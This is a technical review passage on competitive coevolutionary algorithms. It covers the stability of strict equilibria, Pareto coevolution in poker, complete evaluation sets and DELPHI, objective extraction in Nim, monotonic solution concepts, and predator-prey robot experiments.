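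### When an algorithm keeps a strict equilibrium

Benford and Lehre ask how much mutation an algorithm can tolerate without losing an equilibrium it has found. They measure how well established the equilibrium is by the share of all possible pairings in which both members play their equilibrium strategies. For example, if 60% of one population and 50% of the other play these strategies, the share is 30%.

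They call an algorithm γ-stable if, for some δ > 0, whenever the equilibrium strategy starts with a share of at least γ in a population of size λ, the probability that its share drops to γ or below within e^(δλ) generations is at most e^(−δλ). In a large population, the share is therefore very likely to stay above γ for a very long time. They prove that no ordinary algorithm of this kind could keep it there for longer than exponential time, because there is always a tiny chance that every copy of the equilibrium strategy mutates in the same generation.

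Let q be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged, so a high q means weak mutation. If a and b are the shares of the two populations that play equilibrium strategies, and selection picks such strategies with probabilities A(a,b) and B(a,b), then the expected share of equilibrium pairings in the next generation is at least about

q × A(a,b) × B(a,b).

The algorithm is γ-stable if this is above γ for every a and b with ab = γ. So if q is below γ, even perfect selection, with A = B = 1, can't make the algorithm γ-stable.

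Mutation can stop a rare equilibrium strategy from spreading. If selection chooses the best of k randomly drawn candidates, a rare strategy can become at most k times as common in one round. The share of pairings in which both sides play equilibrium strategies can therefore grow at most k² times. If the fraction q of these pairings that survives mutation is below 1/k², mutation destroys them faster than this kind of selection can multiply them.

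The table gives the smallest q for which Benford and Lehre's formulas guarantee stability in zero-sum games with one strict equilibrium. Under the tournament rules, the algorithm draws some learners and some tests, then keeps the learner whose worst result against those tests is best. It chooses tests in the same way.

| Share γ to keep | Minimum for any rule | Pairwise dominance | Tournament, 2 candidates and 2 opponents | Tournament, 10 candidates and 10 opponents |
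| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 68% | 59% | 32% |
| 10% | 10% | 86% | 65% | 24% |

Stronger selection can maintain a 10% share at a much higher mutation rate. The larger tournament can do so with an average of up to about 0.7 bit flips per string, compared with about 0.07 for pairwise dominance. However, the larger tournament needs 200 encounters for each pair it selects, while pairwise dominance needs three.

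With pairwise dominance and the smaller tournament, a 10% share is harder to keep than a 30% share. An equilibrium learner is sure to win a comparison when its opponents include equilibrium tests, but the two seldom meet when both are rare. For the same reason, the guarantees disappear when the share is small enough, about 1% for the larger tournament.

A runtime theorem may guarantee only one copy of the equilibrium strategy in each population. With populations of 10,000, that is one pairing in 100 million, far below any share that the stability guarantees cover. Benford and Lehre say a goal for future work is to design algorithms that reliably build up an equilibrium from a single copy.

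They tested the predictions on three zero-sum games with 50-bit strategies: a Bilinear game altered to make its equilibrium strict and unique, a randomly generated variant of it, and a game that earlier researchers had designed to be hard for learning algorithms. They started populations of 10,000 with various shares at the equilibrium, and ran PDCoEA and the smaller tournament 25 times for each combination of starting share and mutation strength. In every game, the boundary between keeping and losing the starting share fell between the theoretical limits. Its position varied between games, so the remaining gap between the limits may reflect differences between the games rather than loose proofs.

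The experiments support the thresholds, but the runs were too short to test retention over very long periods. According to the paper, each run lasted 400,000 payoff evaluations, which is only about 13 generations of PDCoEA at three evaluations per selected pair.

Benford and Lehre also prove a bound on regret that covers both finding the equilibrium and keeping it. Regret here means the extra payoff that the players could have earned by each playing the best fixed reply to what the other did, which differs from the regret in minimax regret. The theorem applies if an algorithm is γ-stable and, from any starting populations, reaches a share of γ in an expected time of at most τ(λ). If the algorithm outputs the current strategies with the best worst-case results, its long-run average regret is at most τ(λ)e^(−cλ) for some positive constant c. When τ grows polynomially, this bound shrinks exponentially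 as the populations get larger. The algorithm may still lose the equilibrium occasionally, but it finds it again and spends nearly all its time there.

These results don't extend to mixed equilibria, which are never strict because every strategy in the mixture does equally well against the other side. The theory therefore excludes Hawk–Dove in a single population, rock-paper-scissors and the four-learner matrix. The games it does cover are those in which equilibrium is easiest to use as a goal, because one strategy for each side is a complete solution.

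### Opponents who make mistakes

An equilibrium strategy can be poor at exploiting a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, while paper wins every time. An equilibrium strategy does profit from some mistakes. In the four-learner matrix, the even mixture of A and C earns 6 against t2, which the test side should never play. But it earns 4.5 against t1, t3 or any mixture of the two, so it gains nothing when the opponent chooses badly between them.

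Preparing for perfect opponents seems wasteful if real ones are fallible. Suppose that, according to records, an opponent plays t1 70% of the time and t3 the rest. A then averages 6.3, well above 4.5, so a programmer who trusts the records should choose A. This choice follows the maximum expected utility concept, with the opponent's habits as the distribution of tests.

The case for equilibrium is that the records may stop being accurate, perhaps because the opponent notices A and switches to t3, against which A scores 0. If the probability of this switch is s, A averages 6.3(1 − s), which is better than 4.5 only if s is below about 29%. The equilibrium mixture needs no estimate of the opponent's habits or of how quickly they will change.

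An intermediate strategy that plays A 60% of the time instead of 50% raises the average against the recorded habits from 4.5 to 4.86 but lowers the guarantee from 4.5 to 3.6. How much of the guarantee to give up for a better result against likely opponents depends on the use, and the equilibrium condition doesn't determine it. The guarantee seems worth having in a game against strangers who study their opponents.

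The worst-case argument for equilibrium also applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In the aircraft game, wing 1 is part of the best equilibrium but scores 0 if the other side supplies engine 2, so playing one's part in an equilibrium guarantees nothing if the other side doesn't play its part. Even in a zero-sum game, the guarantee holds only against tests that the search has taken into account.

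## Pareto coevolution and the use of every opponent as a separate objective

An average, a worst result and an equilibrium all combine payoffs from different tests. Two pairs of researchers proposed keeping the payoffs separate. Ficici and Pollack (2001), in *Pareto Optimality in Coevolutionary Learning*, treated each agent that a learner meets as a separate objective and tried the idea on the Majority Function. Noble and Watson (2001), in *Pareto coevolution*, tried it on poker.

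Pareto coevolution borrows from multi-objective optimization and treats each opponent as a separate objective. A car designer who cares about speed and cost can keep every design that no other design dominates, without deciding how much a faster car is worth. Pareto coevolution likewise keeps the learners that no other learner dominates and breeds from them.

Noble illustrates this with a small table of payoffs to the player in the row. The averages are added here.

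| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| C | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A dominates B, and D dominates C. A wins more from B and C than D does, but D beats A, so neither dominates the other. Selection by average score would favour A, while Pareto selection keeps both A and D.

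Pareto selection gives some protection against cycling. If rock, paper and scissors are all in the population, none of them dominates another, so no strategy is discarded just because the one that beats it has become common. But if only rock and paper are present, paper dominates rock, and Pareto selection discards rock just as selection on average score would. Noble calls the payoffs from one generation a "noisy, partial window" onto the true payoff matrix.

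### Evolving poker players

In the German seminar paper *Evolutionäre Algorithmen*, Herrmann and Mittelbach describe Noble and Watson's experiment in detail. The game was limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with four betting rounds and fixed bet sizes. A strategy consisted of two probabilities, 24 whole numbers and four on-off switches. The probabilities governed bluffing and check-raising (checking in order to raise later). Each betting round had six of the whole numbers, which set which hands were worth playing, which counted as strong, and how much to bet or call.

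Noble and Watson started with 100 random strategies. In each generation they ran 200 games of 50 hands, each with ten strategies drawn at random, and recorded how many chips every strategy won from every other. The strategies that no other strategy dominated in this matrix became the parents. A similar control algorithm selected strategies by their remaining chips instead. Every member of both final populations then played 1,000 hands at each of two tables of five hand-coded opponents.

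The Pareto players did clearly better on average at both tables, but neither population made a profit at either. One of the evolved strategies, which Noble prints, never bluffs. Before the shared cards appear, it bets as much as it can with an ace or a pair and folds everything else.

The Pareto population also failed to accumulate improvements. Strategies stayed on the front for only about two generations on average, and playing strength did not rise steadily. Noise may be part of the reason. With tables drawn at random, two given strategies meet in about 1.8 games per generation, or 91 hands, and about 16% of pairs never meet. Luck strongly affects which strategy wins chips from the other over 91 hands of poker, and one lucky result can keep a strategy on the front.

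Noble (2002), in *Finding Robust Texas Hold em Poker Strategies Using Pareto Coevolution*, addressed these problems with neural networks as players and a population of only 20. A new player replaced the parent it most resembled only if it dominated that parent. To allow for luck, a player counted as dominating another if it did more than $100 better against at least one opponent and no more than $100 worse against any of the rest.

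The Pareto players again beat the control players in all four versions of the experiment. Players now stayed on the front for longer as the run went on. This is partly expected, because the replacement rule removes a player only when a similar newcomer dominates it, but Herrmann and Mittelbach report that the players also grew stronger. Only the two versions that started from sensible handwritten networks produced profitable players. Noble reported losing on average to the best of them.

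The $100 allowance for luck can bring back some of the intransitivity that Pareto selection was meant to deal with. Suppose three players face the same three opponents. The first player wins $150, $75 and $0 from them, the second wins $0, $150 and $75, and the third wins $75, $0 and $150. Under Noble's rule, the first dominates the second, the second dominates the third, and the third dominates the first, which is a cycle that ordinary dominance can't form.

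### What makes a good test

In the poker experiments, the same players served as learners and as tests. When tests evolve in a separate population, they need their own score. A test that beats every learner does not show which learner is better. Ficici and Pollack's work on Pareto coevolution introduced the alternative to scoring tests by wins that Yo and de Jong later used, which is to score a test by the distinctions it makes between learners. The direction of a distinction matters, because a test that favours learner a over learner b provides different information from one that favours b over a. Here are the distinctions in the four-learner matrix, including t0, the test on which every learner scores 0.

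| Test | Average payoff to learners | Distinctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t0 | 0 | none |
| t1 | 4 | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, D over C |
| t2 | 4.75 | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D |
| t3 | 4.25 | B over A, C over A, D over A, C over B, C over D |

A rule that rewards tests for keeping learners' payoffs low would choose t0, the only test that makes no distinctions between learners. The distinctions also show that t2 is redundant given t1, but t3 is not, even though learners score higher on t3 than on t1.

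### Replacing all the tests with a few

The tests t1 and t3 together make eleven of the twelve possible distinctions among the four learners. No test makes the twelfth, D over B, because B dominates D. The two tests therefore form what De Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), call a complete evaluation set. A set of tests is complete for a given group of learners if, whenever some possible test favours learner a over learner b, a test in the set does too.

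Their main theorem is that comparing learners by dominance on a complete evaluation set gives exactly the same result as comparing them by dominance on their underlying qualities, which the algorithm cannot see. In chess, these qualities might be skill in openings and skill in endgames. To link these qualities to payoffs, the theorem assumes that learner a is better than learner b on some quality if and only if some possible test favours a over b.

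For the first direction of the proof, suppose that a dominates b on the complete evaluation set. If b were better on some quality, it would do better on some possible test, and therefore on some test in the set, which contradicts the dominance. So a is at least as good as b on every quality. Since a beats b on at least one test in the set, it is also better on at least one quality.

Now suppose that a dominates b on the underlying qualities. No possible test favours b, because a test can favour b only if b is better on some quality. Some possible test favours a, so a test in the set does too. Therefore a dominates b on the tests in the set.

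A complete evaluation set for n learners needs at most one test for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of learners, so 100 learners need at most 9,900 tests. De Jong and Pollack give the slightly looser bound of n². Neither bound depends on how many tests exist, which matters for a game like chess, where the number of possible opponents is astronomical.

If a learner's underlying qualities are defined as its payoffs on all possible tests, the assumption holds automatically, and the theorem means that the small set ranks the learners exactly as the set of all tests would. If the qualities are something else, the assumption can fail. In Watson and Pollack's intransitive numbers game, (4, 4) beats (6, 3), while (5, 5) loses to it. So (4, 4) does better than (5, 5) on the test (6, 3), even though (5, 5) is higher on both dimensions. Adding tests can't correct this, because even the set of all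 tests gives the wrong comparison.

The ranking in the theorem is also only by dominance. A and C tie with an average of 4.5 on t1 and t3, but A leads by 6 to 4 when t2 is included, so a programmer who wants the highest average can't safely discard t2.

### The DELPHI algorithm

A complete evaluation set has to be found, and it can stop being complete when new learners arrive. An algorithm that could generate every possible test, and kept each one that made a new distinction, would eventually complete the set for a fixed group of learners. De Jong and Pollack's practical version is DELPHI, short for Dominance-based Evaluation of Learners on Pareto-Hillclimbing Individuals. It spends only one step on the tests before moving on to the learners:

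1. Create new learners and new tests by mutating the current ones.
2. Run every learner on every test, and note which distinctions each test makes.
3. Replace a test with its own offspring if the offspring makes all the same distinctions and at least one more.
4. Replace a learner with a new learner that dominates it on the current tests.
5. Go back to step 1.

Step 4 is stricter than the original proposal, which kept every learner on the front. De Jong and Pollack found in preliminary experiments that non-domination alone was too weak a requirement, and that learners could get worse under it.

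They tested DELPHI on variants of the numbers game. In the compare-on-one problem, learners and tests are lists of numbers, and only the test's largest number counts. The learner passes if its number in that position is at least as high. For example, a learner passes the test (2, 7) if its second number is 7 or more, whatever its first number is. The aim is to raise all of a learner's numbers, so they measured each learner by its lowest one.

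Learners can over-specialise. If every test in the population has its largest number in second place, a learner gains nothing from raising its first number. In the hardest version, learners had five numbers, and each mutation changed two of them by random amounts between −0.15 and +0.05. About 86% of the mutations that raised at least one number lowered another, so a number that no test measured would tend to fall.

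De Jong and Pollack averaged results over 100 runs of 1,000 generations each, with 50 learners and 50 tests. On an easy two-dimensional problem, in which a learner had to match the test on every number, all the methods made some progress and DELPHI made the most. On the hard version of compare-on-one, the methods that let only a test's own offspring replace it kept improving on all five numbers. The others over-specialised, and some of their learners' numbers fell.

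Two of the failing methods also scored tests by their distinctions. One divided the credit for a distinction among the tests that made it. The other allowed a new test to replace any test it dominated, not just its parent. Rewarding distinctions was therefore not enough by itself, probably because a test can be useful later even if it makes no distinctions now, for example because every current learner passes it. Any new test that makes a distinction dominates such a test and, under the second method, can replace it, so the population may lose its last test of that number.

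In a further experiment, they rotated the qualities by 30 degrees so that these no longer matched the numbers in the lists. The tests still lined up approximately with the new qualities, and the learners improved on both. In a longer paper, *Ideal evaluation from coevolution*, de Jong and Pollack (2004) report that DELPHI and one variant sustained progress where all the comparison methods over-specialised.

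These problems suit DELPHI because a learner can be high on every number at once. When qualities conflict, step 4 can be too strict. If the population in the four-learner matrix were all A, for example, B and C could never enter it, because neither dominates A. De Jong and Pollack say their replacement rule is sufficient when a single best learner exists, and refer readers elsewhere for methods that spread a population over the front. The experiments are good evidence that DELPHI can keep its tests covering every quality, but they don't show that it can find a whole front.

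### From many tests to a few dimensions

Many tests measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty. A learner that clears a two-metre high jump has also shown that it can clear one metre. In *Automated Extraction of Problem Structure* (2004), Bucci, Pollack and de Jong used this idea to define a problem's "underlying objectives" precisely and to give an automatic procedure for finding them from payoffs.

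Suppose each learner either passes or fails each test. An axis is a list of tests in order of difficulty, such that every learner that fails an easier test also fails the harder ones. A learner's position on the axis is the hardest test it passes. A set of axes is correct if one learner is at least as good as another on all the tests exactly when it is at least as far along every axis. The dimension of the problem is the smallest number of axes in a correct set.

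De Jong and Bucci's *Objective Set Compression* (2008) applies this to a small game of Nim, which Jaśkowski and Krawiec also use in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*. The game has two piles, one with a single stick and one with three. Players take turns removing one or more sticks from one pile, and in Jaśkowski and Krawiec's version the player who takes the last stick loses. A strategy specifies a move for every position, which gives 144 strategies. Many of them always produce the same results as others, and merging those leaves six strategies for the first player and nine for the second.

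The game is small enough to work out by hand. The first player is sure to win by taking all three sticks from the larger pile, and sure to lose by taking two of them. The other two openings depend on the reply:

- Opening 1 takes the single stick and leaves a pile of three.
- Opening 2 takes one stick from the larger pile and leaves piles of one and two.

After each of these openings, the second player has a weak reply (w) that loses for certain, a strong reply (s) that wins for certain, and a medium reply (m) that leaves one pile of two sticks. After m, the first player wins by taking one stick and loses by taking both. Each of the nine opponents combines a reply to opening 1 with a reply to opening 2, so "sw" replies strongly to opening 1 and weakly to opening 2. In the table, 1 means the first player wins.

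| First player's strategy | ww | wm | ws | mw | mm | ms | sw | sm | ss | Position on the two axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure win | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| Opening 1, then take one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 2) |
| Opening 1, then take both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Opening 2, then take one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |
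| Opening 2, then take both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Sure loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

One axis consists of the opponents mw and sw, and the other of wm and ws. A strategy's position on each axis is the number of opponents on that axis that it beats. These positions reproduce all the dominance relations among the six strategies, so two dimensions replace nine. For instance, opening 1 followed by taking one stick is at (1, 2). It dominates the strategy at (0, 2), but neither dominates nor is dominated by the one at (2, 1).

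The payoffs determine the number of dimensions but not what each one means, so an axis need not correspond to a single skill. Jaśkowski and Krawiec suggest that the axes of chess might include control of the centre and endgame play. In the Nim table, the axes correspond to how well a strategy copes with replies to each opening, but they aren't the only axes that fit the payoffs. Jaśkowski and Krawiec's own solution has three opponents on one axis and one on the other. In the labels above, it amounts to mw, sw and sm on the long axis and ws on the short one, or the same with the openings swapped. The long axis therefore mixes replies to both openings.

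Several algorithms build these axes during a search, including the Dimension Extracting Coevolutionary Algorithm, which De Jong and Bucci introduced in 2006. Jaśkowski and Krawiec's Coordinate System Archive (COSA) keeps the learners on the current front and tries to keep one demanding test from each axis. It then adds the learners and tests needed to preserve the distinctions among those already kept. On the compare-on-one problem, COSA outperformed two earlier archives, including the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, by two measures of true quality.

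COSA saves computing time by accepting more axes than may be necessary. It sorts all the tests into the smallest possible number of lists ordered by difficulty. In Nim, no two of ws, mm and sw are comparable in difficulty, so COSA needs at least three lists, although two axes would be enough. Compare-on-one is a favourable problem for COSA because the problem was designed with separate dimensions. A real game might have too many dimensions for the reduction to help.

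### When almost everyone is on the front

With many conflicting tests, dominance rules out few learners. If payoffs are again independent and never tie, about 5 out of 100 learners will be on the front with two tests, about 14 with three, and more than 90 with ten. In Noble and Watson's poker population, each strategy had 99 others as objectives. Real payoffs are usually correlated, which makes the front smaller, but noise in the results makes it larger.

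A learner can also get onto the front by doing well on a single test. In the four-learner matrix, a new learner that scored 10 on t3 and 0 on t1 and t2 would join the front because no other learner scores 10 on t3. Its average would be 3.33, the same as D's. Except when it breaks ties, an additional test can add learners to the front but not remove them, so a search that keeps finding unusual tests will tend to accumulate specialists.

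The front also doesn't determine which of its members the user should deploy. Herrmann and Mittelbach illustrate this with ten apples to divide between two people. Giving all ten to one person is Pareto optimal, and so is giving five to each, because in both cases neither person can get more unless the other gets less. Choosing between them requires another standard, such as fairness.

The usual reply is that this is an advantage, because using the average or the worst case requires a choice before the search begins, whereas the front lets someone choose after seeing the alternatives. Herrmann and Mittelbach describe the front's purpose as supplying a set from which a human decision-maker or another procedure can choose.

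Very little is lost by waiting to choose a solution concept if the search finds the whole front. The learner with the highest average is always on the front, provided every test has some weight in that average. At least one learner with the best worst case is on it too, because any learner that dominates such a learner has a worst result at least as good. In a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the front also contains enough learners to build an equilibrium mixture, as it does in the four-learner matrix.

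The reply is convincing for an engineer who can compare a dozen final valve placements at leisure, but it is weaker while the search is still running. When 90 of 100 learners are on the front and only 50 can be kept, the algorithm has to drop some that no other learner dominates, and the rule it uses to choose them will affect where the search goes. For example, if it keeps the learners with the highest averages, it will often discard one like B, which doesn't have the best average under any weighting of the tests.

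## Which solution concepts allow monotonic progress

A coevolutionary algorithm with limited storage has to discard candidates, and it may later need some of them. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) asked whether an algorithm that stores every candidate it discovers, and periodically reports the best solution found so far, would keep reporting better solutions. Progress is monotonic if successive solutions improve, and never get worse, by a stated standard.

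Ficici argues that whether monotonic improvement is guaranteed depends on the solution concept. Nash equilibrium guarantees it, but the concept that the conventional coevolutionary algorithm implements doesn't, even with a perfect memory.

### Changing the answer without forgetting anything

Under maximum expected utility, an algorithm with a perfect memory can still go backwards. Suppose it has found tests t1 to t3 and all four learners in the matrix, and it weights all the tests found so far equally. It then finds t4, which has the same payoffs as t3, and later t5, which has the same payoffs as t1. The table shows the learners' averages at each stage.

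| Tests found so far | A | B | C | D | Reported solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t1, t2, t3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | A |
| t1 to t4 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.25 | 3.5 | C |
| t1 to t5 | 5.4 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | A |

The algorithm reports A, then C, then A again. Each report is correct given the tests found at the time. But if these five tests are the only ones that exist, A's true average is 5.4 and C's is 4.2, so the second report was worse than the first.

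If the tests were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the averages would converge and reversals would become rare. But competitive coevolution favours tests that beat the current learners, as in the best-reply cycle between A and C, so it could easily find tests in the order shown here.

### A preference relation without a fitness function

To judge whether reports improve without relying on a fitness function, Ficici built a standard from the solution concept itself and called it weak preference. His definition assumes that everything is finite. Jung and Rowe (2013), in *Convergence of preference functions*, give a close variant without this restriction, in which y ranks at least as high as x if, whenever x is a solution given some set of results, further results could make y a solution.

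In the five-test example, running the remaining tests always ends with A as the solution, so A ranks at least as high as C. Once all the results are in, nothing can make C the solution, so A ranks strictly above C. The switch from A to C therefore moved to a lower-ranked solution.

A solution concept is monotonic in Ficici's sense if a candidate that stops being a solution never becomes one again. Jung and Rowe call this property convexity, following an observation by Bucci. It ensures that a new solution never ranks at or below the one it replaced. If y replaced x but x ranked at least as high as y, further results could make x a solution again, which the property rules out.

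This guarantee is fairly weak. The relation leaves some pairs unranked, so the new solution may be neither better nor worse than the old one. Improvement can also go on forever without reaching a solution. In Jung and Rowe's example game, candidates are whole numbers and the larger number wins. An algorithm that reports the largest number found so far improves with every change, but there is no largest number. If the number of candidates is finite, each can be replaced only once, so the reported solution must eventually stop changing.

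Bucci and Pollack (2007), in *Thoughts on solution concepts*, show that algorithms that climb the weak preference order are vulnerable to a kind of bloat, meaning growth without a matching gain in quality. They suggest this may explain the bloat researchers had already seen in practice.

### How the main concepts fare

Nash equilibrium has the property because a pair of strategies stops being an equilibrium only when the search finds a strategy that one side would gain by switching to. With a perfect memory, that strategy stays available, so the pair can never be an equilibrium again. In the five-test example, the even mixture of A and C paired with the even mixture of t1 and t3 remains an equilibrium throughout, because adding t4 and t5 gives neither side a better strategy to switch to.

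The same reasoning applies to maximization over all test cases, which requires a solution to get the best payoff on every test. Once another learner beats a candidate on some test, later results can't undo that. Jung and Rowe give another example with this property, a concept that accepts any candidate that has met a fixed standard on every test so far. An engineer could, for instance, accept a valve placement if it has kept water flowing to at least 80% of sites in every damage scenario tried, and a single failure would rule it out permanently.

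The best worst case and the Pareto front do not allow monotonic progress. Suppose a search starts with only learner B and test t1, then finds learner A, and then finds test t3.

| Learners found | Tests found | Best worst case | Pareto front | A Nash equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | t1 | B | B | B with t1 |
| A, B | t1 | A | A | A with t1 |
| A, B | t1, t3 | B | A, B | B with t3 |

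B drops out when A scores 9 to its 4 on t1. It returns when t3 holds A to 0.

The last column also shows a limit of the Nash equilibrium result. The pair of B and t1 never returns, because the learner would gain by switching from B to A. But the learner's half of the equilibrium goes from B to A and back to B. If t1 and t3 are the only tests, the reported learner's guaranteed payoff falls from 4 to 0 and then recovers, even though the reported pairs count as monotonic. This matters to anyone who will deploy only the learner. The problem disappears in symmetric zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where both sides have the same strategies and can use the same mixture. A strategy that beats that mixture then rules it out permanently.

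Treating the whole Pareto front as a single solution doesn't guarantee monotonic progress, because ties can bring back an earlier front. Suppose the search has found only A and C, which both score 0 on t0. With t0 alone, both are on the front. Adding t1 removes C, and adding t3 brings it back, which restores the original front. According to Jung and Rowe, Ficici adapted Pareto dominance to prevent such returns, but in his version the choice between candidates with equal results depends on the order in which the search ran the tests. They object that, because of this dependence, the method wouldn't work if several populations shared or merged their results.

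A solution concept that doesn't allow monotonic progress can still settle on the right answer. Jung and Rowe prove that the Pareto front does when the number of candidates is finite. The best worst case may never settle if there are infinitely many tests, even with only two candidates. Suppose both candidates lose n points on the nth test. The candidate that has faced the harder tests looks worse, so the preferred candidate can keep changing as the search tries harder tests on one and then the other.

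### Expected utility and MaxSolve

Edwin de Jong claims that his archive method MaxSolve guarantees monotonicity for maximum expected utility. This seems to contradict the example in which the solution went from A to C and back, but both can be right if they rely on different measures of progress.

In that example, the reported learner is A, then C, then A again, and its total payoff over the tests found so far rises from 18 to 21 to 27. As long as payoffs are never negative, a new test can't lower any learner's total, so the highest total can't fall. If every test is pass or fail, this total is the number of tests that the reported learner is known to pass. The example still fails Ficici's standard, because A returns after being discarded.

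This is only a possible reconciliation, since the abstract of the MaxSolve paper doesn't state the standard of progress. A rising total is also weak evidence of improvement, because it goes from 18 to 27 between the first and last reports even though both name the same learner.

### Current, past and possible opponents

In predator-prey simulations, an improvement in the predators can hide one in the prey. If both improve at the same rate, neither side's score changes. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, drawing on Miconi's 2009 work, distinguish three kinds of progress:

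- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including ones that the population has never met.

A perfect memory can help with historical progress, but it doesn't contain opponents that the search has yet to find. Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame" keeps the best individual from every generation as an opponent for later generations. Simione and Nolfi say that this guarantees historical progress but not global progress. The claim about historical progress seems too strong if the algorithm selects learners by their average score. In the five-test example, C replaces A even though C averages 4 on the first three tests and A averages 6.

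In earlier experiments by Nolfi and Floreano, robots that evolved against a hall of fame kept improving against its members, yet ended up less effective than robots that evolved without one. A proposed explanation is that the growing number of old opponents made the population settle too early on a local optimum. Random opponents, by contrast, are always new but never get stronger. Samothrakis, Lucas and Runarsson got much poorer results on the board game Othello with random opponents than with a variant of MaxSolve.

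Measuring historical progress can also take a lot of computation. A master tournament plays each generation's champion against every other generation's champion. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) calls such methods impractical for its robot duels, in which one comparison between two strategies takes 288 games. It instead uses Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament, which keeps a list of dominant strategies and adds a new champion only if it beats every strategy already on the list. If a population cycles from rock to paper to scissors, the list gains rock and paper and then stops growing, because scissors loses to rock. A growing list is therefore good evidence against simple cycling, but it doesn't show how the latest strategy would do against new opponents.

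### Predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi tested for historical and global progress with simulated wheeled robots in a three-metre square arena. The predator and prey populations each had 80 robots, controlled by neural networks whose connection strengths evolved. Predators scored well for catching prey quickly, and prey scored well for avoiding capture.

Their "generalist" algorithm tries to remove robots that improve against a few opponents while getting worse against the rest. It works in phases:

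1. Choose 10 of the 80 opponents, and the robots that do best against them.
2. Evolve those robots against only the chosen opponents for 100 generations.
3. Test the evolved robots and the original population against all 80 opponents, and keep the best 80 robots.

The two populations periodically swap roles. The standard version chooses opponents that differ in which robots can beat them, and gives more weight to results against strong opponents. A simplified version chooses the opponents with the highest average scores and ranks robots by their unweighted average score. The control was an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm that evaluated every robot against all 80 opponents throughout, with no separate validation step.

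Simione and Nolfi ran each algorithm five times for 150,000 generations. To measure historical progress, they checked whether robots did significantly better against older opponents than against current ones. For global progress, they checked whether later robots did significantly better than earlier ones against opponents from the final generation. The table gives the generation up to which they found each kind of progress.

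| Algorithm | Historical, predators | Historical, prey | Global, predators | Global, prey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Ordinary coevolution | none | none | none | none |

The standard algorithm's only significant result was for prey at generation 80,000. Its last-generation predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, so they had improved a lot despite their low score against current prey. Simione and Nolfi found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with an obstacle in the arena.

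The experiments are good evidence that coevolution can keep improving for a long time without an archive of past generations, since the generalist algorithm keeps only its current populations. They also show that progress doesn't require a monotonic solution concept, because Simione and Nolfi's stated goal, maximum expected utility over all possible opponents, can fail Ficici's test.

The evidence for global progress is weaker. The earlier robots had never faced the opponents from the final generation, but those opponents came from the same runs and were far from representative of all possible opponents. Simione and Nolfi also found that robots from the standard algorithm did better against opponents from the other two algorithms than against opponents from their own, which suggests that the standard algorithm produced stronger robots. But the robots used to judge the opponents all came from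 the standard algorithm, so the comparison wasn't neutral. The study also had only five runs per algorithm and used many significance tests. Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that doing well against a limited set of validation opponents doesn't guarantee global progress, but they argue that few strategies work against many different opponents, and that those that do are likely to work against others too.

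### Guaranteed progress can be slow

A guarantee of monotonic progress doesn't ensure any particular rate of progress. An algorithm could meet it by reporting its first candidate forever, since its answer would never get worse. Yo and de Jong noted in 2007 that archive methods had no bounds on how quickly their answers improve.

Runtime analysis has since supplied such bounds for some coevolutionary algorithms on particular games. *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* (Hevia Fajardo and Lehre, 2023) analyses a simple algorithm on the Bilinear game. The algorithm finds the Nash equilibrium efficiently if it scores candidates by their worst encounter, but almost certainly needs exponential time if it scores them by their average. Knowing that Nash equilibrium is a monotonic concept would not help a programmer choose between these scoring rules. An algorithm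 may also lose an equilibrium it has found, so Benford and Lehre had to analyse retention separately.

Insisting on monotonic progress can also lower expected performance. Popovici and Kenneth De Jong's 2009 paper, *Monotonicity versus performance in co-optimization*, examines the relation between the two. In the earlier example, a search has tried B on all three tests but A only on t1. A's expected average is 6, against 4 for B, but its true average could be as low as 3. If the true average of the reported solution must never fall, the search has to keep reporting B, even though A has about a 94% chance of being better.

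This requirement is stricter than Ficici's, since it concerns true quality rather than whether discarded solutions return. But choosing a solution concept because it is monotonic in his sense can also lead to a solution that serves the user's goal less well. For someone who wants the highest average over t1, t2 and t3, the best choice is A, which averages 6, while the Nash equilibrium mixture of A and C averages only 5.

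The usual defence of the monotonic guarantee is that it need not slow the search. Yo and de Jong propose using an efficient coevolutionary algorithm to generate new candidates and a monotonic archive to select which to keep. The generator can then cycle or lose good candidates without making the archived solution worse. This seems a good arrangement when a run may have to stop at any time, though the extra encounters needed to maintain the archive take computation away from the search. The guarantee also assumes that the generator supplies sufficiently diverse candidates, and producing them may be the hardest part of the problem.

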